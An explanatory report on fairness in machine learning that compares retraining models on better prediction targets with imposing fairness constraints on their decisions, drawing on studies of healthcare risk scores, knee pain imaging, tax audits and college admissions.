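# Changing What a Model Is Trained to Predict, or Constraining Its Decisions Afterwards: Two Routes to Fairness in Machine Learning

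## What a model is trained to maximise, and where fairness can enter

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how decisions based on statistical predictions treat different groups of people. Lenders use such predictions to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to shortlist applicants, and judges consult them when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. A predictive model can put people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex or income even if nobody intended it to. Researchers have proposed two broad remedies. One is to change what the model predicts, for example a patient's need for care instead of the money spent on that patient. The other is to leave the prediction alone and adjust the decisions so that the groups fare alike by some measure.

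### From past records to a decision

Suppose a firm wants a model to help with hiring. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) compares the firm's starting data to a spreadsheet. Each row is a person the firm hired in the past. One or more columns record how that person did in the job. The remaining columns, called features, hold what the firm knew from the application, such as education and experience. The developers choose one of the performance columns as the target, which the model will predict. Each entry in that column is a measured outcome, or label.

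A training procedure then looks for a formula that turns features into a prediction of the label with as little error as possible. Somebody has to define "error", and a loss function does that job. A common choice is the squared difference: if a salesperson closed 10 deals and the formula predicts 7, the loss for that row is 9. Write $x_i$ for the features of person $i$, $y_i$ for the label, $f$ for the formula and $\ell$ for the loss. Training picks the $f$ that solves

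$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The average on the right is the objective function in its simplest form. Some authors flip its sign and maximise it instead, which gives the same formula. The developers then test the formula on rows they kept out of training, since a formula can fit the training rows by luck.

The fitted formula gives each new applicant a score, and the firm needs a decision rule to turn scores into hiring decisions. It might invite everyone above some threshold, or rank the applicants and take the top 20. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on rankings with a fixed number of places, because most organisations have a budget and cannot select everyone who looks good enough. When the number of places is fixed, any change that brings one person in pushes another out.

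Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people conflate two algorithms. The screener takes an applicant's features and returns a score, and the trainer is the procedure that produces the screener. People decide which past cases to include in training, which outcome to predict and which features to make available. After that, the process is largely mechanical. If left-handed police officers have performed like right-handed ones, the trainer will not rely on handedness, whatever the developers believe about it. Anyone looking for the source of an unfair result should therefore start with the choices that went into the trainer, especially the choice of outcome.

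### Somebody picks the target

The same paper illustrates this with the hiring of police officers. Some past officers were good at making arrests, and others were good at building rapport with the community. If the developers use arrests as the outcome, the model will rank applicants who are likely to make arrests highest, and over the years the department will fill up with such officers. If rapport has been measured and they use that instead, the model will rank the same applicants differently, and the department will eventually have a different mix of officers. The developers could also combine the two into an index of productivity, but they would have to choose the weights. The data cannot determine which outcome or weighting is right, because that depends on what the police are for.

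Most targets involve a choice like this, including ones that look obvious. Lenders want to predict default, but Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that a lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as default. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of a sales manager who wants "good" employees but may settle for predicted sales figures because they are easy to monitor. The two researchers spent six months observing a corporate data science team. They found that the team kept renegotiating what its models should predict, and that explicit moral considerations were rarely part of those discussions.

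In these examples, the outcome of interest differs from the measured outcome. The outcome of interest is what the decision-maker cares about, such as ability to benefit from college. The measured outcome is what the data contain instead, such as first-year grades. The outcome of interest is often impossible to observe. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) says that developers usually select a reasonable stand-in and treat it as the real thing. Sometimes the stand-in is merely narrow. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) mentions the temptation to reduce the purposes of higher education to the future grades of admitted students.

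A narrow target does not necessarily favour one group over another. Label bias is a more specific problem, which *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes as occurring when models are trained on proxies that systematically diverge from the outcome of interest. For fairness between groups, this divergence matters when it differs by group. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of credit histories that include only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, borrowed more from informal lenders, so the records understate how reliably their members repay. Arrest records similarly mismeasure crime wherever police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct.

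Ordinary testing will not reveal the problem, because the test data carry the same faulty labels as the training data, and a model that reproduces the fault scores well. Passi and Barocas conclude that when training and test data share the same mislabelling, there is no way to know when the model is wrong. They also name two other ways a target can disadvantage a group, even when the records are accurate. The chosen quality may really be less common in that group, or the available features may predict it less well there. These problems differ from label bias, and the same remedy is unlikely to work for all three.

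People increasingly choose a model's prediction target with help from an AI system. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. Each task contained a hidden difficulty. For example, a child-welfare hotline needs to predict how much danger a child will face if nobody investigates the call, but the records include children whose families were investigated and received services, and who may have fared better as a result. A model trained on all the records will rate such children as low-risk. The usual fix, which is valid under suitable assumptions, is to train only on the cases that nobody investigated.

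Without a hint in the prompt, the first six models Zhang and Coston tested never made this repair in child welfare or health care. Five newer models made it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, nearly every response was correct. The experiment did not cover faulty stand-ins, which are probably harder because no simple restriction of the rows will fix them. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Analysts in that position may not notice that other measures were available.

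### Three things called "changing the objective"

The formula above has several parts that a developer can alter, and people say "change the objective" about all of them.

The most direct change is to predict a different outcome. The developers replace arrests with community rapport in the column of $y_i$ and train the model again. Everything else can stay the same, but someone must have measured the new outcome, or be able to.

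A developer can also keep the same underlying event and score it differently. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) studied how the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, chooses whom to audit, using audits of about 72,000 randomly sampled returns. From the same audit results, they could train a model to predict either the probability that a taxpayer had understated the tax due by more than $200 or the number of dollars understated. For example, a taxpayer with a 90% chance of a $300 error ranks above one with a 20% chance of a $40,000 error by probability, but below them by expected dollars ($270 against $8,000). In the tax data, switching to dollars moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes. The line between rescoring an event and choosing a new outcome is not perfectly sharp, since a yes-or-no flag and a dollar amount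 are strictly different columns, but the switch required no new measurements.

The remaining alteration leaves the outcome and its scoring alone and adds terms for groups. One version puts weights on the rows. Kamiran and Calders devised a scheme of this type, which *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (2019) uses as a point of comparison. Say that 60 of 100 men in the data repaid their loans and 40 of 100 women did. Give each man who repaid a weight of 50/60 and each woman who repaid a weight of 50/40, and do the reverse for those who defaulted. In the weighted data both groups repay at the same rate, so sex no longer carries information about repayment. Another version adds a penalty to the objective:

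$$\min_f \; \text{error}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{gap}(f),$$

where the gap is some difference in how the model treats the groups and $\lambda$ is the price the developer puts on it.

Weights and penalties change the objective function but not the target the model learns to predict. A model with a heavy penalty for unequal treatment still learns from the recorded arrests, grades or repayments, so the penalty does not address objections to the records themselves. In substance, a penalty therefore belongs with the fairness constraints.

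### Constraints during training and after it

A fairness constraint requires some statistic of the decisions to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Developers can impose it while they fit the model. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) look for the classifier with the lowest error among those that satisfy the constraint. Their method turns the constraint into penalties. It fits a model, checks which constraints the model violates, increases the penalties for those violations, and fits again with new weights on the individual rows. It stops when no new model would lower the penalised error, and no new penalties would raise it, by more than a small margin. The result is a random mixture of the models fitted along the way.

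The alternative is to apply a post-hoc constraint to a finished model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) worked out the standard method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They keep the model's score but give each group its own threshold, chosen to satisfy the constraint with as few errors as possible. Training doesn't have to change, which helps when a model is complicated or an outside vendor owns it.

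An in-training constraint needs access to the training data and the freedom to refit the model, while a post-hoc constraint needs each applicant's group at the moment of decision, which an organisation may not know or may not be allowed to use. Agarwal and colleagues add that adjusting a finished model is not guaranteed to find the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint. Hardt and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that adjustment does give the best possible constrained classifier if the original score was already the best possible prediction from the available information. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how good the original score was.

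What should the constraint equalise? Three answers dominate the literature. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the decision-maker selects a person, $Y=1$ when that person's measured outcome is positive, and $G$ for the person's group, which is either A or B. Demographic parity demands equal rates of selection:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B).$$

Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and others, find two faults with demographic parity. A lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, and still comply as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor of repayment.

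They propose to compare like with like instead. Equal true positive rates means that, among people whose measured outcome is positive, both groups have the same chance of selection:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\, G=B).$$

One fairness criterion, applied to lending, requires that people who would repay a loan get one at the same rate in every group. Hardt and colleagues call this "equal opportunity". This report uses a plainer name to avoid confusion with the older philosophical principle of equality of opportunity, which holds that circumstances of birth should not decide outcomes.

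Equalized odds is stricter. It adds the same demand for people whose measured outcome is negative, so that false positive rates match as well:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

One threshold per group generally cannot match two rates across groups at once, so the post-hoc method may have to randomise some decisions. Two applicants from the same group with the same score can then get different decisions.

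A perfect predictor, with $\hat{Y}=Y$ for everyone, always satisfies equal true positive rates and equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues count this as a virtue, and it is one as long as $Y$ is accurate. They treat $Y$ as the true outcome, but in practice it is the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. Demographic parity is the only one of the three criteria whose formula does not contain $Y$.

### A college with 80 places

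In an invented example, a college has 80 places and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 50 applicants have potential, meaning that they would do well under equal conditions. The college cannot see potential, only grade records, which show 50 successes in group A but only 30 in group B. The other 20 applicants with potential in group B are equally able, but their grades don't show it because of poor schooling.

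Suppose the college trains a model on the grade records, and the model identifies every recorded success with no false alarms. No test that the college can run on its own data would reveal a problem, because the 20 hidden applicants look exactly like the people in B who would not have succeeded anyway.

The college suspects that its admissions are unfair to group B. It could impose one of the three constraints on its decisions tomorrow, using the records it already has. It could instead look for a better measure of success and retrain the model on it, which may take years and may fail. Can any of the constraints make up for the 20 successes missing from the records, and if so, will the extra places go to the right people?

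## The case for predicting a different outcome

The college in the example could start with its own records, which miss 20 able people. Researchers who favour changing the target think that much unfairness enters through faults like this one, when somebody chooses the column to predict, and that it is better to remove it there than to compensate for it in the decisions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that a model trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that such bias is harder to detect than other kinds. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to the Fairlearn fairness toolkit, also traces many harms to the way people turn a real problem into a prediction task. The best evidence for this view comes from a hospital.

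### Patients ranked by what they would cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide whom to consider for them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial tool. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

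The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. They knew the commercial model's outputs, but also its inputs and what it was trained to predict, which outsiders usually cannot see. They also had each patient's later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The model predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. If they scored below that but at or above the 55th, it prompted their doctors to consider the programme.

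As a forecast of spending, the score treated the two groups about equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

$$E[Y \mid R=r,\ \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R=r,\ \text{White}] \quad \text{for every score } r.$$

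Here $R$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the equation roughly held when $Y$ was spending but failed badly when $Y$ was health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in blood sugar alone would imply a 30% difference in mortality.

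The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 per condition on White patients and $1,500 per condition on Black patients. A correct forecast of $6,000 then describes a White patient with three conditions or a Black patient with four. A model that predicted spending more accurately would give these two patients the same rank more reliably, so more data and better training would not help.

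Average costs alone hide the problem, because Black patients in the sample cost more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540). But they also had more active conditions, with an average of 1.90 against 1.20.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including transport, inflexible jobs, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Whatever the causes, care that people cannot get adds nothing to their recorded spending, so a model trained to predict spending will underestimate how sick they are.

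An auditor who compared the score only with spending would have approved it. A year earlier, Loftus, Russell, Kusner and Silva had pointed out that a classifier can satisfy either calibration or equalized odds and still preserve a bias already in the recorded outcome. Their essay is collected in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader compiled by Stoyanovich and Wood.

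### The same data with three targets

If the target was the cause, a new target should change the result even when everything else stays the same. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models on two thirds of their data and checking them on the remaining third. All three used the same features, without race. The first predicted total cost in the coming year, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. For each model, the researchers examined the patients ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

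| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The middle columns show how much of each outcome the selected patients accounted for. Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences were only a few percentage points. The share of Black patients in the selected group nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom row.

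The second column of percentages matters most for a hospital concerned about costs. Care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, and the researchers note that it does not reduce costs overall. Patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, against 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, so the hospital would have lost very little by that measure. A model trained on avoidable cost would have captured a larger share than either, while selecting more Black patients than the total-cost model.

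Predicting a different outcome did not require the hospital to treat patients differently by race. The models did not use race as an input, though the researchers needed it to check the results. To apply a post-hoc constraint, the hospital would have needed the patient's race for every decision.

The study's best-known figure comes from a separate simulation, which used the original commercial score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced White patients just above that cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next patients in each group were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group to 46.5%.

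The model retrained to predict health instead of cost reached 26.7%, not the simulation's 46.5%, which people sometimes quote as the result of that change. Two differences explain much of the gap. The simulation used patients' recorded health, whereas a model has to forecast it. The simulation also swapped only White patients for Black ones, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off never displaced a healthier White patient above it. The 46.5% shows how far the old ranking was from treating equally sick patients alike at the cut-off. The move from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better estimate of the effect of changing the target.

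The cost score was a screening tool and doctors made the final choice, but their choices corrected the score only a little, and much less than a different target would have done. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of the score, keeping each band's actual enrollment rate, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had instead picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, at the same rates, the figure would have been 26.9%.

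### The manufacturer's index, and two objections

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the product's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal risk scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The researchers suggested replacing the cost target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the same features, sample and training procedure. With this change, the excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

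That is a large effect for one change, but the choice of measure favored it. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, the health part of the index was a prediction of the number of active chronic conditions. The 84% therefore measures improvement in the quantity that the company had just added to the target. Blood pressure or blood sugar would have been a more independent test.

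The researchers then began working unpaid with the manufacturer to predict several dimensions of health and build the improvements into a later version. *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, reports that they also offered other organisations free help in removing bias from health algorithms. This help was potentially relevant to many organisations. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted cost, and hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools.

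Critics can fairly object that a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition usually enters the records after a doctor diagnoses it, and people who have trouble getting care have fewer chances of a diagnosis. Black patients in this hospital made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) even though they were sicker. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the count would understate their needs, and the true gap would be larger than the study found.

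Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has many dimensions and that no single measure captures it precisely. They partly address this by checking laboratory results and vital signs, which do not depend on a doctor's choice of diagnosis and show the same pattern. This check is incomplete because someone still has to order a blood test. But a new target only has to be less distorted than the old one, which was known to be distorted by more than a thousand dollars per patient per year.

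The other, more fundamental objection is that the sickest patients may not be the ones the programme helps most. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes might gain a great deal from regular calls by a nurse, while someone with more conditions, all well managed or beyond treatment, might gain little. The outcome of interest is the difference the programme would make to each patient, which the records don't contain. To estimate it, the hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, preferably by assigning some places at random.

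The researchers raise this point themselves. They describe finding the patients who will benefit most as a problem of causal inference, which health systems simplify by assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. They argue that anyone who accepts this assumption should want a good measure of need, and that spending is a poor one for Black patients. They also argue that any of their three targets could be considered a reasonable guide to benefit. This answers someone who wants to keep predicting cost, but it doesn't show that chronic conditions are the right target, and the study doesn't estimate how much the programme helped anyone. Avoidable cost may be the closest of the three to measuring benefit, since it counts spending on the emergencies the programme is meant to prevent, but that spending still depends on who gets care.

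### Asking the patient instead of the radiologist

The hospital's faulty target was a sum of money, but many medical models are trained to predict an expert's opinion, and developers consider them successful when they agree with the expert. In his slides *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, Obermeyer argues that this is the wrong aim when the experts may be overlooking something. His example is a 2021 study of pain from knee osteoarthritis by Pierson, Obermeyer and three others.

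Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Much of the medical literature concludes that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress or poorer access to therapy. That conclusion assumes that radiologists measure the damage correctly. They usually grade it from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957. Obermeyer notes that the original studies were of coal miners in Lancashire and did not report their race or sex.

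The team used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Counting each knee at each visit separately gave 36,369 observations. They trained a neural network on about two thirds of the patients and held out 1,295, of whom 16% were Black, for the final test. The network's only input was the image, and its main target was the patient's own pain score for that knee, on a questionnaire scale from 0 to 100 where lower numbers mean more pain.

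The radiologists' readings did not disappear altogether. For each knee the training procedure minimised

$$\big(Y - \hat{Y}\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \big(C_j - \hat{C}_j\big)^2,$$

where $Y$ is the reported pain, each $C_j$ is one of 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and hats mark the network's predictions. The second term encouraged the network to learn medically meaningful features along the way. The researchers used only the pain prediction as their new measure of severity, and chose the final settings by how well the network predicted pain.

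They then asked how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could account for. They fitted the regression

$$\text{pain}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Black}_i + \gamma\,\text{severity}_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

in which the size of $\beta$ is the gap between Black patients and others whose knees have the same severity, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains unexplained for that knee. Without any measure of severity, the gap was 10.6 points. Using the radiologists' grade reduced it to 9.7, and using the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The grade thus explained 9% of the racial gap and the network 43%. For the gaps by income and education, the network explained 32% and 30%, against 16% and 8% for the grade.

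The results could affect treatment, since doctors tend to offer knee replacements to patients whose X-rays look severe. The team simulated a rule that offers surgery when both pain and X-ray severity are high. When they measured severity with the network instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, even though the threshold kept the total number of severe knees the same. They call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would have done well.

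Reported pain may reflect more than the knee. Two people with identical knees can report different pain because one sleeps badly or has lost a job. Obermeyer replies that the network is given only the picture, so if it can predict pain from the picture, that part of the pain is in the knee. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because the network makes the same prediction for two knees it can't tell apart, however stressed their owners are, and the differences between such people average out in training.

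But an X-ray can show more than joint damage, such as the patient's body weight. If the network could recognise a patient's race or income from the image, it might predict more pain for groups that report more pain, and the gap would shrink for the wrong reason. To test for this, the researchers measured how much reported pain rose with each one-point rise in the network's prediction. It rose by 0.94 points without controls, by 0.83 after they controlled for race, income and education, and by 0.77 when they controlled instead for the clinic, age, body mass index, past injuries and several other characteristics. The network also predicted pain better than the grade within each racial, income and education group. Most of its signal therefore seems to come from something other than these patient characteristics.

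The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and it left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. Nobody could say which features of the knee it was using. The training data also mattered, not just the target. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included Black patients.

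The study supports the conclusion that the patient had information about the knee that the radiologist's grade lacked, and that training a model only to agree with the radiologist would not have rewarded it for finding that information. Obermeyer makes a broader claim on one of his slides, "Algorithms should learn from nature, not humans," which is a little loose because a pain score is also a human report.

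### Why projects end up with the targets they have

In both medical cases, a better target was available to people who looked for it. Passi and Barocas argue more generally that whether a model meets some standard of fairness often depends on what it predicts, so the choice of target can create or avoid unfairness. They observe that an employer may be able to find another target that serves the business at least as well and excludes fewer people from a disadvantaged group. The hospital experiment is an example of this, at least if the goal is to prevent emergencies.

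The company that Passi and Barocas studied helps explain why organisations don't look for such targets in the first place. Its subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Its staff agreed that a good lead was someone who brought the dealer business, which came to mean someone that particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the team could not train a model on that data.

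The analysts turned to credit scores, which influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped between suppliers. The common belief in the market was that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the analysts tried to predict whether a person's score was above 500. Near that threshold, the models did slightly better than chance, and after two more months without progress the company halted the project.

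Each step was a sensible response to the data at hand. Medical spending probably became a standard target in a similar way, since insurers record it thoroughly and the data are widely available. Obermeyer describes the same problem with knees. Every hospital has an archive of X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays matched with patients' pain are much harder to find. Obermeyer and colleagues write that label bias can be fixed without new statistical techniques, but that a new label takes knowledge of the field, the right data and room to experiment. A college that wanted to predict potential would have even more trouble finding a suitable label.

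Teams can at least test the target they have. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research review, describes a check that social scientists call predictive validity, which tests whether the proposed target also predicts other outcomes that it should be related to. The hospital data suggest that the check should also compare groups, because a team that runs it on everyone together could easily approve a target that fails one group. Spending would have passed the check across all patients, since the 3% whom the cost model ranked highest had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. The fault appeared only when the researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score.

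A test of this kind cannot show which target is better when the targets serve different aims. Passi and Barocas compare the two targets that CarCorp considered. A model trained on dealers' past decisions would have given nearly every applicant some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have repeated whatever prejudices those dealers had. A model trained to predict which applicants had scores above 500 would have excluded everyone below that score, including people whom some dealers had financed before. It might also have sent dealers the kinds of applicants they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which target is fairer, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about giving each applicant a chance at a loan or about correcting the dealers' habits.

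## The case for aiming at potential instead of measured performance

The hospital's patients were ill whether or not anyone had billed for their care, so researchers could look for a better record of their illness. A college that wants to select on potential has a harder problem. An applicant whose bad school never taught algebra may not know any, in which case a better test would not help, even though the applicant would have learned algebra at another school. People who want selection to track potential think the college should take into account what the applicant would have learned there.

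Proponents give two reasons for aiming at potential, the first of which is fairness to applicants. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, distinguishes three views of equality of opportunity. On the narrow view, a college should treat applicants alike if they are alike now. This leaves open what "alike" means, so even an employer who hires whoever will accept the lowest pay could claim to meet the standard. On the broad view, which the chapter traces to the philosopher John Rawls, society should arrange its schools and other institutions so that children of equal ability and ambition have equal prospects. On the middle view, colleges and employers that have to choose before society has done this should judge each applicant as the person they would have been with comparable opportunities. Otherwise, someone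 who missed out on a good school will miss out on college for the same reason.

The other reason to aim at potential is that it serves the institution's own interest. If some applicants will catch up once they get a chance, a college that looks only at past grades will turn away some of its best future students. This reason does not apply to applicants whose disadvantage the college cannot repair, though the fairness argument still might.

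A Texas law reflects the middle view. It guarantees a place at a state university to everyone who graduates in the top 10% of their high school class, whatever the quality of the school.

### What the records show, and about whom

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) sets out what a decision-maker must assume before any claim of fairness can hold. It distinguishes three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities on which a college would like to base its decision, such as grit. The observed space contains what is measured instead, such as a score on a grit questionnaire. The decision space contains the resulting decisions. Each space has a distance that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. The paper mostly discusses features, but *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz,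 2018) applies the same distinction to the label, so that the construct is the outcome of interest and the observation is the measured outcome.

Friedler and colleagues call a process $f$ fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions:

$$d_P(x,y) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_O\big(f(x), f(y)\big) \le \varepsilon'.$$

Here $d_P$ is the distance between two people's true qualities, $d_O$ is the distance between their decisions, and the two thresholds define "close". Nobody can check this condition directly because the construct space is unobservable.

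Structural bias is a distortion that shifts whole groups relative to each other, unlike measurement errors that affect everyone alike. As an example, Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, work differently for African-American students. They measure structural bias by dividing the change in distances between groups by the change in distances within groups. They call a process non-discriminatory if this ratio stays low from the construct space to the decisions.

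The construct space cannot be observed, but two assumptions can be made about it. "What you see is what you get" means that the records preserve the true distances between people, up to a small error. "We're all equal" means that all groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities.

Suppose a college assumes that "what you see is what you get", and two applicants' true readiness differs by 2 points out of 100. If measurement alters any difference by at most 3 points, their records differ by at most 5. If the college's rule then alters differences by at most 1 more point, their final ratings differ by at most 6. A rule that treats similar records similarly will therefore treat similar people similarly. This guarantee applies to ratings but not to yes-or-no decisions, because any cut-off will separate some nearly identical people.

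The "we're all equal" assumption supports a different rule, demographic parity. If the groups have nearly the same distribution of readiness, and the college gives them nearly the same distribution of decisions, then the process as a whole cannot have pushed them apart. This holds however badly the records distort the groups, even if the college doesn't know how they do so, which makes demographic parity attractive to anyone who distrusts the records. But the guarantee covers only groups, so the college may still choose the wrong members of each.

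No selection rule is right both when recorded scores are accurate and when they understate one group's readiness. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, their recorded scores average 70 and 60 with the same symmetric spread, and a college has room for half of the applicants. It can use one cut-off of 65 for everyone, or equalise selection rates with cut-offs of 70 for A and 60 for B. If the records are accurate, the separate cut-offs reject an applicant from A with 67 and admit a less ready one from B with 62. If the records understate everyone in B by 10 points, the applicant with 62 is really at 72, and the single cut-off wrongly rejects them while admitting the applicant with 67. The recorded scores are identical in both cases, so the college can't use them to choose between the rules. If the records understate B by only 4 points, the single cut-off admits too few applicants from B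 and the separate cut-offs admit too many.

Yeom and Tschantz connect these assumptions to the standard fairness constraints. They look for a constraint that stops a model from widening the true gap between groups but still permits a perfect predictor of the construct. Demographic parity does this if "we're all equal" is true, and equalized odds does it if "what you see is what you get" is true. If the records are biased, however, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still widen the true gap. If the groups really differ, demographic parity limits accuracy. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of the other would truly succeed, no model with equal selection rates can be right about more than 90% of people, averaged over the two groups. Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often true and propose a range of intermediate ones, but someone would still have to supply a parameter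 for how biased the records are.

### Comparing people with others in their circumstances

The economist John Roemer has a method for judging how well people have done given where they started. His *Equality of opportunity* (2002) attributes a person's success to circumstances, effort and policy. Circumstances are things a person cannot control, or that society does not want to hold them responsible for, such as their parents' education. Effort consists of the actions society does hold them responsible for. A type is the set of people who share circumstances.

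Roemer measures each person's effort by rank within their own type instead of comparing effort directly across types. Circumstances also influence how hard people try, so the spread of effort within a type is a characteristic of the type. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 among advantaged people and from 0.25 to 1.25 among disadvantaged people. An effort of 1.25 would put someone at the very top of the disadvantaged type but only at the 25th percentile of the advantaged one. Roemer concludes that a disadvantaged person with that effort tried very hard and an advantaged person with the same effort did not.

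Under equal opportunity, people at the same rank would do equally well whatever their type. No policy can usually achieve this at every rank, so Roemer looks at the worst-off type at each rank and chooses the policy $\varphi$ that gives those people the best results on average:

$$\max_{\varphi} \int_0^1 \min_t \; v^t(\pi, \varphi)\, d\pi.$$

Here $v^t(\pi,\varphi)$ is the outcome for someone at rank $\pi$ in type $t$. Calculating it doesn't require observing effort. If more effort always leads to a better outcome, and a policy treats everyone in a type alike, a person's outcome rank within their type is also their effort rank. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), Heidari, Loi and colleagues applied this idea to predictive models by requiring that people at the same rank within their types face the same distribution of benefits.

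Suppose the outcome is a place at college, and ten applicants compete for four places. Five went to well-funded schools and scored 92, 88, 85, 79 and 71. The other five went to poorly funded schools and scored 83, 76, 70, 64 and 58. Selecting by score admits the applicants with 92, 88, 85 and 83, only one of whom went to a poorly funded school. Selecting by rank within each type of school admits the top two from each group, so the applicant with 76 replaces the one with 85.

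This is demographic parity with types as the groups. It avoids Hardt and colleagues' objection about careless selection within one group, because the college has to take the highest-ranked people in every type. The Texas law is the same rule with each high school as a type. But under this rule the college never compares the applicant with 85 to the applicant with 76, and *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) describes this drawback of Roemer's view as an "apples and oranges problem".

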